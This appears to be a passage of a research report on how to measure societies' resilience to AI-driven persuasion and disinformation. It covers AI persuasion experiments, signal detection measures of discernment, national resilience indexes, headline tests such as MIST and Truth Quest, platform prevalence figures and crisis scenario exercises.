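In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on British adults. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. Anyone who had tested the public with the older version one year and the newer one the next would have concluded that Britons had become over a third easier to persuade, when only the model had changed.

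An attacker can get such an improvement without a leading company's newest model. The researchers took a small, freely available model and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. That raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, equal to or slightly above that of the older GPT-4o.

Chokepoint defenses have this problem too. DNA screening tools, for example, missed AI-redesigned proteins. But a redesigned protein still has to work as a toxin, which limits how far the attacker can change it. A persuader can switch to another topic or medium, or target a few officials instead of the general public. A resilience score would therefore have to specify the attacker and the date, for example "against GPT-4o of March 2025, in nine minutes of text." Repeating the test with each new model would keep the score current and would mostly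 require money, but no test can include methods that nobody has invented yet.

### Doubt can pass for discernment

A useful measure of resilience to persuasion has to separate discernment from a general readiness to doubt. Someone who refuses to listen to anyone would get a perfect score on a test that recorded only how little he changed his mind, but he would also ignore a doctor who correctly told him that his medicine had been recalled. Psychologists have a method for separating the two, called signal detection theory.

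In this theory, every headline strikes a reader as more or less plausible. True headlines feel more plausible than false ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader accepts any headline whose plausibility exceeds a threshold. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average plausibility of true headlines and that of false ones, in standard deviations. Readiness to doubt, written *c*, is how far the reader's threshold lies above the midpoint between those two averages. A negative *c* means the reader leans toward believing.

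If *H* is the share of true headlines people accept and *F* is the share of false ones, then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 40% becomes −0.253.

Suppose a group accepts 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. Their d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78, and their *c* is about −0.14. Two training programs each cut acceptance of false headlines to 25%.

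| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After program A | 70% | 25% | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| After program B | 55% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.27 |

A funder who looked only at belief in false headlines would rate programs A and B as equal. But program A made people much better at telling true headlines from false ones, while program B barely changed that ability and made people more doubtful of true and false headlines alike. People who learned nothing, but raised their threshold for believing any headline until they accepted 25% of false ones, would still accept 54% of true ones, which is nearly the result program B achieved.

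The difference matters because people generally see more true news than false. Suppose 90 of every 100 headlines are true. Before training, people wrongly reject 27 true headlines and wrongly accept 4 false ones, for a total of 31 mistakes. Program A reduces the total to 29.5, and program B raises it to 43. Program B would be better than no training only if believing a falsehood did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a truth, as it might in some emergencies.

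Researchers who have applied the same approach to real training disagree about what it shows. Much of the dispute concerns Bad News, an online game in which more than a million people have spread simulated misinformation to learn six common tricks. Early evaluations mostly compared average ratings before and after play. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five of those studies, which covered Bad News and a similar game called Go Viral!. They measured discernment as the probability that a person rates a random true item above a random false one, which is a more flexible measure than the related d′. Where the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve discernment and players came away rating all news as less reliable, so on this evidence the games resemble program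 B.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They pooled 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants, and found that these improved discernment without increasing general doubt.

Two months later, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, returned to an experiment in India that had found an unusually large benefit from the game. Participants in that experiment had always rated the same set of headlines after the game, and that set may have been easier than the one they rated before it. Seabrooke and her co-authors swapped the two sets for about half of their 150 Indian participants and found no significant change in discernment or doubt. Their sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit. Any benefit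 may well be slight, since discernment improved by at most 0.2 standard deviations in the other experiments they list for which they give a size.

Researchers on both sides have some stake in the answer. Simchon's co-authors include Sander van der Linden, who helped write the first evaluation of Bad News. Two of the three people who ran the new Indian test had published the critical reanalysis.

Interventions other than games may also increase doubt. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports that fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation had both effects in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

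Researchers can reach different verdicts from the same data, depending on the formula they use. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a trial of a briefing on how misinformation works. The gap between people's average ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.23 on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. But the probability that a person rated a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, which was barely significant (p = .047). The average gap was the trial's main measure, so the cautious reading is that the briefing had no proven effect, but a funder who wanted a positive result could cite the rise in probability instead.

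None of this work measures resistance to a long conversation with an AI. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how people respond to sound and unsound arguments from the same persuader. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of attitude. If that holds up, people were responding to how much the AI told them and had little ability to filter out what was inaccurate.

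### Judges disagree about what counts as manipulation

Calculating d′ requires knowing which claims are true. Fact-checkers can establish that for most headlines, but the policy positions in the persuasion experiments have no correct answer. When an AI moves someone 13 points toward a position on immigration, one observer may think the person was misled, while another may think the person changed their mind after hearing the evidence.

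Researchers don't agree on basic terms such as "misinformation". *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) cites a survey of 150 misinformation specialists in which 43% defined it as false and misleading information, while 30% also required that it be spread unintentionally. Under the narrower definition, a campaign that deliberately used AI to deceive voters would not involve misinformation, at least until the voters began passing on the false claims.

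Truthful persuasion raises the hardest cases. An AI could argue against a proposed nuclear power plant by describing one real accident after another without ever mentioning how rare they are. Every sentence would pass a fact-check. One judge might call this manipulation because the overall picture is misleading, while another might call it advocacy because human campaigners do the same thing every day. Whoever designs the test has to side with one of them, and the public's score will depend on that choice.

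A test designer can avoid the argument by sticking to settled facts, which is sensible, but the test then leaves out the contested questions on which a persuader would most want to move people. Letting a government decide is also unattractive, because a ministry that graded citizens' beliefs about its own policies would have an obvious interest in the result.

In *Mitigating (Dis)information Vulnerability With Situational Risk Awareness And Human-Centered Approaches*, Balčytienė and Iarovyi (2023) call online disinformation a "wicked problem," meaning one so tangled that no single definition can lead to a single solution. They add that resilience lacks a clear-cut definition. Organizations that rank countries by resilience still have to choose one.

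### Good individual judgment can still produce bad decisions

Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer. Each decides independently and has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. Now suppose they all vote as the same AI model advises, and it is right 70% of the time. Every voter has become more accurate, and a test of individual judgment would show an improvement, but the majority is now right only 70% of the time.

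A population of fairly gullible people may still decide well if its courts, newspapers and scientific bodies catch most errors before anyone acts on them. In other cases, the average citizen's skill at judging headlines hardly matters, because an AI seeking a permit for a data center might need to persuade only one official.

Juraitė and colleagues found scholars who describe resilience as a collective phenomenon that arises from people talking to and influencing one another. The persuasion experiments didn't capture this, because each participant talked to one stranger and then answered alone, without a chance to ask a friend whether the argument made sense. Researchers could put AI persuaders into juries, committees or online groups and score the group's decision. Nothing in principle prevents this, but it would cost more, because a jury of twelve yields one decision instead of twelve separate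 results.

### Attitudes may not predict conduct

Most persuasion research records what people say they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also recorded what people did. They had AI models talk to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions, which participants could then sign with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

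The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few combinations and strategies, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, but other results fit this pattern. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

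Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already supported it. An AI could therefore get many sympathizers to act while barely changing a country's opinion polls.

Signing a petition takes a minute and requires no sacrifice, whereas people in a crisis act under fear and time pressure and often take cues from their neighbors. Suppose a river is about to flood a town and AI-run accounts claim that the evacuation order is a hoax. Last year's survey may have found that 80% of residents trust official warnings, but researchers can't tell from that how many will leave within the hour. They can't send a false flood warning to a real town to find out, although exercises with volunteers can get somewhat closer to an answer.

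### What money and data could fix

Paying people to talk to an AI is cheap. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, 5,000 half-hour sessions would cost £30,000, and the same test in 20 countries would cost £600,000, excluding salaries and software. Governments could afford to repeat this every year with the newest models, which would greatly help them keep up with attackers.

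Testing on simulated people would be cheaper, but it doesn't seem to work yet. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, the researchers also gave their briefing to an AI model playing 50 different people. The gap between its ratings of true and false claims grew by 1.29 points, more than five times the change in real participants. A funder who relied on the simulation would have greatly overestimated the briefing's effect.

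Money and data would help with several other obstacles. Platforms could share records of failed campaigns, and researchers could score groups as well as individuals and measure more of what people do. The method for measuring discernment already exists, and larger trials with comparable headlines should eventually settle the argument about games such as Bad News. Researchers would still be able to measure only part of how people behave in a real crisis, mainly for ethical reasons.

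Fewer of the obstacles are matters of principle. A country can't be compared with a copy of itself that nobody tried to persuade. Someone also has to decide what counts as manipulation and how much doubt is worth accepting to prevent one false belief. The nine-to-one ratio in the headline example is a judgment about harm, and well-informed people could reasonably put it at three or thirty instead. A foundation could make these choices for itself and have a usable measure within a year or so, but another foundation that chose differently could rank the same programs in a different order, even with the same test and the same people.

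## What do national indexes of resilience to disinformation measure?

Several research groups have published indexes of national resilience to disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose. A resilience index combines several indicators into one score that ranks countries by how well they should withstand disinformation. Most of the indicators describe conditions that researchers expect to help or hinder disinformation, such as the quality of schools or the strength of public television. Others come from surveys in which people describe their experience of the news. None of the indexes discussed here records how a population behaved when someone tried to mislead it.

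### How weights decide a ranking

To build an index, researchers choose indicators, put them on a common scale, decide how much each should count, and add them up. Because the indicators come in different units, such as test scores and numbers of internet users, researchers often convert each figure to a z-score, the number of standard deviations a country lies above or below the sample average. They then reverse indicators such as polarization, so that a higher number always means more resilience.

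Which country ranks first can depend on how the index weights its components. Suppose two countries are each scored from 0 to 1 on trust in the news, low exposure to disinformation, and literacy.

| | Trust | Low exposure | Literacy | Average, equal weights | Average, trust counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Country B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

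Country B leads with equal weights, but country A leads once trust counts more than 1.25 times as much as each of the other two components. The ranking can therefore change even when neither country has. Researchers could estimate the right weights if they had a good measure of the harm disinformation does in each country, but they would then have little need for the index.

Another limitation of z-scores is that they only compare countries with one another. If a new AI model made every population twice as easy to mislead, the average would change along with each country's underlying score, and every z-score would stay the same.

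### What goes into the main indexes

Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, compared 18 Western democracies on seven conditions. They expected a country to be less resilient if it had a polarized society, strong populist politicians, low trust in the news, weak public broadcasting, audiences scattered across many outlets, a large online market, or heavy use of social media for news. For example, a large market attracts people who invent stories to earn advertising money, and a broadcaster that most people watch can correct a rumor for all its viewers at once.

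They then used cluster analysis to group countries with similar profiles. Canada and 11 countries in northern and western Europe formed a resilient group. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a polarized group with low resilience. The United States, which they judged the most vulnerable, was in a group of its own. France, the remaining country of the 18, is in none of the three groups.

The Epistemic Vulnerability (EV) index, by contrast, relies entirely on surveys, with 36,775 respondents in 20 Western democracies. It combines three national averages: how often people think they encounter disinformation, how much they distrust professional news media, and how far they feel unable to tell true from false. Hungary was the most vulnerable country, followed by Greece, with the United States fourth. Polarization and populism are not part of the score but were tested separately as possible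 causes. Countries with stronger populist parties and more ideological polarization tended to be more vulnerable, but because all the data describe roughly one period, they can't show which came first.

Peißker, Cowburn and Klinger (2025), in *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies*, applied the framework of Humprecht and colleagues to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, where elected leaders had weakened democratic institutions to varying degrees. They added indicators for media capture, meaning how far political elites control the media, and for the strength of civil society. With these indicators included, Hungary scored lowest of the 20 European countries in their sample. Slovakia scored highest of the four added countries, around the middle of the sample.

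The best-known ranking is probably the Media Literacy Index, which the Bulgarian foundation Open Society Institute – Sofia has published since 2017. *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026) covers 41 European countries, plus six others in an expanded version. Education makes up 45% of the score, and most of that comes from reading results in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Press freedom makes up 40%, trust in other people 10%, and the use of digital tools for political participation 5%. Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands tied at the top with 71 points out of 100, and Kosovo came last with 16. The foundation describes the index as a measure of "predictors of media literacy," and it includes no test of media literacy itself.

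Two research hubs, one Nordic and one Lithuanian, proposed a longer list of indicators without combining them into a score. Balčytienė and Horowitz, in *How to assess national resilience to online disinformation?*, compared Finland and Lithuania on 30 indicators of politics, media and individual media use. They concluded that either country's resilience was difficult to judge from the results. Adding up the indicators would also have counted the press freedom ranking twice, because it is on the list and is already part of another indicator, the Media Literacy Index.

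### Do the rankings agree?

| | Humprecht and colleagues | EV index | Peißker and colleagues | Media Literacy Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Resilient group | 2nd least vulnerable of 20 | Same group as Finland | 1st of 41 |
| Portugal | Polarized group | Near the middle | Same group as Finland | 17th of 41 |
| Hungary | Not covered | Most vulnerable of 20 | Lowest score | 27th of 41 |
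| United States | Most vulnerable | 4th most vulnerable of 20 | Not covered | 18th of 47 |

The Nordic countries do well on these indexes. The EV index ranks countries in nearly the same order as the framework of Humprecht and colleagues, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of this similarity arises because both count distrust of the news as a weakness. The Nordic countries also do well on many other national rankings, so the similarity suggests that the two indexes measure something similar but does not show that it is resistance to disinformation.

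The two indexes disagree most about the United States. Among the 18 countries that Humprecht and colleagues studied, the Media Literacy Index places it 13th, ahead of Portugal, Spain, France, Italy and Greece. Only five of the 47 countries in the index have a higher reading score for teenagers. The index has no indicator for polarization, public broadcasting or market size, which are among the main reasons the United States did so badly in Humprecht's framework. An adviser to an American foundation could therefore cite a published index to call the country either exceptionally vulnerable or better protected than France.

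Slovakia's position also depends on the index. Peißker and colleagues put it first among the four central European countries, but the Media Literacy Index puts it third, with 47 points, behind Czechia (59) and Poland (54) and ahead of Hungary (43). Part of the difference may be timing, since Peißker and colleagues describe the period up to 2020.

Changing the weights affects the Media Literacy Index less than it affects the example of countries A and B, at least near the top of the ranking. Estonia leads Sweden by 69 points to 68. If trust in other people counted double, Sweden would lead by about 70 to 68, because Swedes trust one another far more than Estonians do.

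A probable clerical error has a larger effect. Montenegro rose from 33rd in 2023 to 26th in 2026 and gained 12 points, the biggest improvement in the table. In *Montenegro Advances in Media Literacy Index, but Still Below the European Average*, the Centre for Civic Education, a Montenegrin organization, described this as some progress, though far from enough. But the reading score listed for Montenegro, 459, is the Netherlands' score in the OECD's PISA 2022 results. The Netherlands is listed with New Zealand's 501, and Moldova with Montenegro's 405. Luxembourg did not take part in that round, and the PISA results from Luxembourg to the Netherlands seem to have slipped by one row. With the scores put back, neither country seems to have changed much. Montenegro would have about 33 points, compared with 32 in 2023, and the Netherlands would have about 65 instead of 71 and drop out of the tie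 for first place.

### Perceptions in place of performance

To test their framework, Humprecht and colleagues used a survey to measure how much disinformation each country has. Respondents were asked whether, in the past week, they had come across stories that were completely made up for political or commercial reasons. The seven conditions together explained 83% of the differences between countries. But Humprecht and colleagues point out that someone who believes a false story won't report having seen one.

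They therefore tried another measure, experts' ratings of how much disinformation each country's government and parties spread. The share explained fell to 40%. With seven variables and only 18 countries, a regression would explain about 41% of the differences on average even if the variables were random numbers (7 divided by 17). Two of the seven conditions, populism and social media use, did predict the experts' ratings individually. The ratings came from the same expert survey as the polarization scores, so they were not a fully independent check.

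Humprecht and colleagues reply that their data were the best available. They write that "we stand by our indicators" and urge others to validate the framework with better data. This reasonably defends the framework as a starting point for research, but it gives a funder little reason to rely on the ranking.

The EV index consists only of perceptions, which suits its main purpose of measuring whether political information has lost its authority with the public. But perceptions are a poor guide to resistance, since people often fail to notice when they are being misled. The question about telling true from false also makes a country look less vulnerable if its people are overconfident. People who doubt their own judgment may be right to, and may check a story before passing it on.

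Reported exposure also depends on how heavily a country is targeted. Balčytienė and Horowitz cite surveys in which 71% of Lithuanians and 58% of Finns said they often encountered disinformation. Lithuania has been a target of Soviet and then Russian propaganda for decades, and experts rated foreign interference online as worse there than in Finland. Lithuanians may report more disinformation because they face more attacks. An index that counts reported exposure as a weakness would give Lithuania a lower score even if its people resisted each attack as well as Finns would.

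The press sometimes claims more for the indexes than the people who build them do. In 2023, Bulgarian National Radio's *Bulgarians most susceptible to disinformation in the EU* said that Bulgaria's last place among EU countries in the Media Literacy Index meant its people "believe misinformation the most." The index has no indicator of what anyone believes. The foundation behind it has encouraged such readings to some extent, for example by writing in *Media Literacy Index 2021* (2021) that the leading countries had the highest potential to withstand fake news. But a disclaimer in its 2026 report says that parts of the problem are very hard to assess and cites the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful.

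### When trust is a weakness

Humprecht and colleagues count trust in the news as a strength because people who distrust professional journalists tend to turn to other sources, some of which spread disinformation. The argument holds only if professional journalists are more reliable than those other sources.

Peißker and colleagues argue that trust in the media is not a sign of resilience where politicians control the news. Poland had the highest media trust of their four countries, and the original framework counted this in its favor. But the Law and Justice party, which governed until December 2023, had taken over the state broadcaster, TVP. Critics widely saw TVP as a channel for party propaganda, and Poles who trusted it were easier for the government to mislead.

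If country A in the earlier example had a news system like this, it would make more sense to count its trust score of 0.9 as 0.1. Its equally weighted average would then fall from 0.57 to 0.30, half of country B's. This change is much larger than any produced by doubling a weight, because high trust now lowers the average.

The measure of audience fragmentation has the same problem. The original framework counts it as a strength when most people follow the same outlet. In Hungary, 60% of people got news from RTL Klub, a foreign-funded broadcaster that stressed its independence from the government, so the high score was probably deserved. But the score would have been just as high if the same share had watched a government channel. Dragomir, Rúas-Araújo and Horowitz, in *Beyond online disinformation*, likewise note that disinformation is not limited to the internet and global platforms.

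To take account of this, Peißker and colleagues let the effect of trust vary with media capture in their regression. They conclude that high trust combined with high capture goes with more exposure to disinformation. Their own figures don't fit that conclusion well. A higher score on their capture indicator means less capture, and the estimated change in reported exposure for each extra unit of trust is

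−0.302 + 0.365 × (capture score).

If the capture score is standardized like the other indices, the association between trust and reported disinformation is −0.67 in a country whose media are one standard deviation more captured than average, and +0.06 in a country whose media are one standard deviation less captured. So higher trust went with *less* reported disinformation where the media were more captured.

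Peißker and colleagues' argument could still hold if people who trust a captured broadcaster don't notice that it is misleading them, and so report little disinformation. But then reported exposure is the wrong thing to predict, and the regression can't confirm the conclusion. They acknowledge that reported exposure may be an unreliable proxy. With only 20 countries, a few unusual ones could also change the result. The best support for their view of trust is the Polish case, which is convincing without the regression.

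Distrust is harder to interpret in a country with a free press. Lithuania ranked ninth in the world for press freedom, yet 48% of its people had low trust in the media, compared with 18% in Finland. Balčytienė and Horowitz ask how much of this distrust is healthy caution, and when it becomes a rejection of reliable news that drives people to worse sources.

Their figures give a partial answer. In Finland, 79% of people tended to trust the press and 11% trusted social networks, a gap of 68 percentage points. In Lithuania the figures were 37% and 22%, a gap of 15 points. Lithuanians trusted social networks twice as much as Finns did, so greater caution alone doesn't explain their lower trust in the press. If the press is generally more reliable than social networks in both countries, Finns seem to be better at choosing whom to trust. This gap is a closer measure of discernment than overall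 trust, but someone still has to decide which sources are reliable, and in a captured media system reliability may vary from one channel to the next.

### Has anyone checked the scores against later events?

A convincing test would record each country's score, wait for a disinformation campaign that reached several countries, and see whether those with higher scores resisted it better. None of the works discussed here reports such a test. The creator of the EV index suggests that future studies should examine how it responds to elections and changes of government.

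The Media Literacy Index report includes two "test cases" that compare the ranking with other survey answers. People in countries with higher scores tended to worry more that Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatened their country's security, and they were less likely to avoid the news. In Bulgaria, for example, 63% of people said they sometimes or often avoided it. Neither result shows that anyone resisted a false claim. Worry about Russia also depends on a country's history. Georgia ranks low, but its people are very worried, probably because Russia occupies part of the country.

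Humprecht and colleagues placed the United Kingdom in the resilient group, but acknowledged that disinformation had been a major problem in its 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. This is the closest their work comes to comparing the ranking with an actual event, and it counts against the ranking. They took it as a sign that heated debates can put even well-protected countries at risk. They also predicted that European countries would probably not have the same problems with disinformation that the United States had in its 2016 election. Researchers could test this prediction against the elections held since then if they could agree on how to measure those problems.

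Later surveys have tested the framework in a more limited way. Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie surveyed people in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and France. Balčytienė and Horowitz report that the survey confirmed parts of the framework but found less evidence that public broadcasters help.

Even an accurate score can quickly become outdated. Slovakia did best of the four central European countries in data up to 2020, partly because its media were relatively free. Slovaks had considered their public broadcaster the most objective source of news, but a government that took office in 2023 closed and replaced it the next year. In Poland, the government that came to power in December 2023 began restoring the public broadcaster's independence. Anyone using the older scores to choose between grants in the two countries could easily have chosen the wrong one.

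### None of them covers a conversation with an AI

The 2026 report on the Media Literacy Index names generative AI as one of the main new challenges, but the index has no indicator for it. None of the indexes and frameworks described here has an indicator of how people respond when an AI tries to persuade them in conversation.

The existing indicators may be poor measures of resilience to that danger. Strong public broadcasting is supposed to help because many people hear the same correction, but a broadcaster can't correct what a chatbot told one person in private. Low use of social media doesn't protect someone who consults an AI directly. Good schools might help, though the experiments on persuasion give no clear reason to expect it.

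Humprecht and colleagues classify the United Kingdom as resilient, and it ranks 10th of 41 countries in the Media Literacy Index. Yet AI clearly changed the opinions of UK participants in the persuasion experiments. Those experiments had no matching group in a low-ranked country such as Bulgaria, so they can't show whether the shift there would have been larger, smaller or the same. Running the same conversations in several countries would show whether the rankings predict susceptibility to this kind of persuasion.

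Until then, funders also can't use the indexes to report results. If a foundation taught a million Bulgarian adults to question a persuasive chatbot, Bulgaria's score in the Media Literacy Index would probably not change, even if the training worked perfectly. Nearly half of the score comes from education figures, mostly the test results of 15-year-olds, and most of the rest comes from press freedom.

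## Which tests and exercises measure resilience more directly?

A foundation that trained a million Bulgarians to question a persuasive chatbot could learn more by testing a few thousand of them than by waiting for Bulgaria's index score to change. Several research groups already test how well individuals judge what they read. Others measure how much misleading material people see on social media, or run exercises in which experts and officials work through a fictional crisis. Most of these methods are cheap enough to repeat, but few involve anyone trying hard to persuade.

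### Judging headlines

Misinformation researchers have often made up their own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) tried to provide a standard one in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*. They had a language model write fake headlines, took real ones from reliable news outlets, and had experts remove unsuitable items. They then used the answers of 409 Americans to pick the best 20 headlines, 10 real and 10 fake. Shorter versions have 16 and 8 headlines. Maertens and colleagues gave the test to another 7,674 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to check that it worked in national samples and to publish typical scores for different ages and regions.

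People who take the MIST mark each headline as real or fake. Someone who marks all 20 as fake gets ten right, the same score expected from guessing. The test also gives separate scores for recognizing real headlines, recognizing fake ones, distrust and naivety, to distinguish discernment from doubt.

The eight-headline version takes less than a minute, but it is too short to reveal much about one person. Someone who gets 70% of headlines right in the long run would get four or fewer of the eight right about one time in five. If 1,000 such people took the test, their average would usually fall within about a percentage point of 70%. However, testing more people doesn't help if the headlines are unusually easy, the problem Seabrooke and her co-authors suspected in the Indian trial of the Bad News game.

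The main weakness of the MIST is that nobody argues with the person taking it. The full version takes under two minutes, or less than six seconds per headline, whereas the AI models in the persuasion experiments had about 14 minutes to persuade people. Headlines also go out of date, and anyone can teach the answers once they are public. Fresh headlines would solve both problems, but researchers would have to validate each new set.

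### A mock social media site in 21 countries

*The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024) tested far more people in a more lifelike setting. In January and February 2024, 40,765 adults in 21 countries saw true and false claims on a mock social media site, where they could like or flag posts, and judged whether each was true. On average they were right 60% of the time. They correctly identified 61% of false and misleading claims and 56% of true ones, so if anything they leaned toward doubt. Satire was the easiest kind of false claim to spot (71%), and honest mistakes were the hardest (54%).

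Finland, the United Kingdom and Norway did best, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss found to be gullible regarding fake news*. Colombia and Brazil did worst, followed by Switzerland, and the United States and France were in the bottom third. These scores are a rough check on the national indexes. They match the framework of Humprecht and colleagues for Finland, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not for Switzerland, which the framework put in its resilient group.

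Respondents who were confident that they could recognize false content did no better than those who were not. This casts doubt on indexes based on self-reports, such as the EV index. Lesher and colleagues note that researchers nevertheless measure perceptions more often than any other aspect of the problem, "in part because it is easiest to do so." So there is some evidence of a streetlight effect in misinformation research, even before funders are involved.

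Self-report questions may still be useful. *Development and validation of the Misinformation Susceptibility Self-Report (MiSS)* describes a 15-item questionnaire on the attitudes and habits behind susceptibility. Its scores had correlations of 0.52 to 0.64 with results on the MIST and on tests with political and health claims, so the questionnaire accounts for at most about 41% of the variation in performance. It would also be a poor way to evaluate training, since participants could easily learn which answers their trainers wanted.

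The biggest weakness of Truth Quest is that it excludes the topics a manipulator would be most likely to use. Lesher and colleagues started with more than 25,000 fact-checked claims. To make the comparison between countries fairer, they removed claims about any country in the survey or its close partners, as well as claims about well-known or controversial topics such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. After more filtering and a trial with 538 Americans, they kept 54 claims.

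Truth Quest also included 12 claims written by the AI model GPT-4, half of them false. Respondents spotted its disinformation more often than disinformation written by humans, by 10 percentage points. This doesn't show that people can resist persuasive AI, because the researchers used the claims almost exactly as the model produced them, and the model could not reply to a doubtful reader. A few short texts from one 2023 model are also weak evidence about the models people use now.

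### Watching how teenagers check a story

PISA will test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in 2029. Students will work in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. Media and Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework* (2026) announced the draft framework in February, and Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) say in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* that they will revise it before the final version.

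In the draft's example task, a student gets instructions through a chat tool, reads a news item on a simulated website, types keywords into a new tab and opens some of the results. A simulated browser could show whether a student checked a second source or just guessed correctly, which the MIST can't. If one of the AI tools were also designed to persuade students of something false, PISA would come closer than the MIST or Truth Quest to testing resistance to AI persuasion.

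Even so, the results would cover only a country's 15-year-olds, who can't vote in most places and don't run its institutions. Schools would also have an incentive to teach to the test. PISA usually changes its extra subject from one round to the next, so the measurement might not be repeated.

### What platforms show people

A population's skill matters less if people rarely see anything false. The EU has developed "structural indicators" for online disinformation because the European Commission wanted to know whether the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of commitments that large platforms helped to write, was having any effect. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) proposed a core set that covers how common disinformation is, where it comes from, who sees it, and how much platforms invest in fact-checking. "Users' resilience" appears only in EDMO's extended set.

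Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization, has led two rounds of measurement on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) covers four weeks in March and April 2025, and *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers October 2025.

For the October round, the team searched for about 100 keywords in each language, on the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics. They collected 3.3 million posts with about 18 billion views. They then drew 500 posts for each platform in each country, giving a post with a million views 100 times the chance of one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers classified the posts, and the team calculated prevalence as

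*P* = *M* / (*M* + *C* + *U*) × 100,

where *M* is the number of misleading posts, *C* the number of credible ones and *U* the number that nobody could verify, such as statements of opinion. "Borderline" posts, which support a misleading story without making a false claim, are not in the formula, and neither are abusive posts.

| Platform | Misleading, spring 2025 | Misleading, October 2025 | Misleading, borderline or abusive, October 2025 |
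|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% | 43% |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% | 34% |
| YouTube | 8.5% | 12% | 27% |
| X | 11% | 11% | 32% |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% | 4% |

These figures describe widely viewed posts on topics that attract falsehoods, so they do not mean that a quarter of everything on TikTok is misleading. Half of the keywords were terms such as "vaccine side effects" and "climate scam" that often or mostly appear in misleading stories. Fact-checkers found that AI had generated 24% of the misleading TikTok posts, so misleading AI-generated posts made up about 6% of the posts in the TikTok calculation (0.24 × 25%).

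The clearest increases were on TikTok and YouTube, the two platforms that gave Science Feedback access to their data interfaces for the October round. The team tried to make the results comparable, but part of the increase may still come from the change in access. Only LinkedIn provided the random sample of posts that Science Feedback requested under EU law.

The formula can be gamed. If a sample has 100 misleading, 250 credible, 50 unverifiable and 100 borderline posts, prevalence is 25%. If 20 of the misleading posts used insinuation instead of false claims, they would count as borderline and prevalence would fall to 21%, although the public would be hardly better informed. Platforms have also had more reason to want a low figure since 2025, when the Commission made the code a benchmark for judging compliance with the Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to reduce risks to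 society.

Prevalence measures how much misleading content reaches people, not how they respond. Science Feedback's "misinformation premium" comes somewhat closer to measuring their response. It compares engagement per post, relative to follower count, for low-credibility and high-credibility accounts. In October 2025, low-credibility accounts on X got about ten times as much. This ratio should fall if users become more discerning, but it could also fall if X changes its ranking algorithm. Engagement also includes angry replies as well as approving ones.

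Neither round measured users' resilience. This doesn't necessarily indicate measurability bias, since Science Feedback set out to assess platforms, and EU law places the duties on platforms rather than users. Still, the project produced no figure for the indicator on EDMO's list that is closest to epistemic resilience.

### Rehearsing a crisis

In September 2025, the British think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, brought together 30 experts to imagine how a crisis might spread through false information. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes the four scenarios they developed.

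The most detailed scenario is a bank run. Hostile states spend months undermining confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible stories. Thieves then steal small sums from real accounts, and propagandists present the thefts as proof of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures spread panic, and banking apps fail under the rush of withdrawals. When one bank requests emergency support, the public takes it as confirmation that the system is collapsing. The other scenarios are a chemical attack that propagandists falsely blame on a minority, a legal system that can no longer verify its records, and a foreign power that uses its control of digital infrastructure as leverage.

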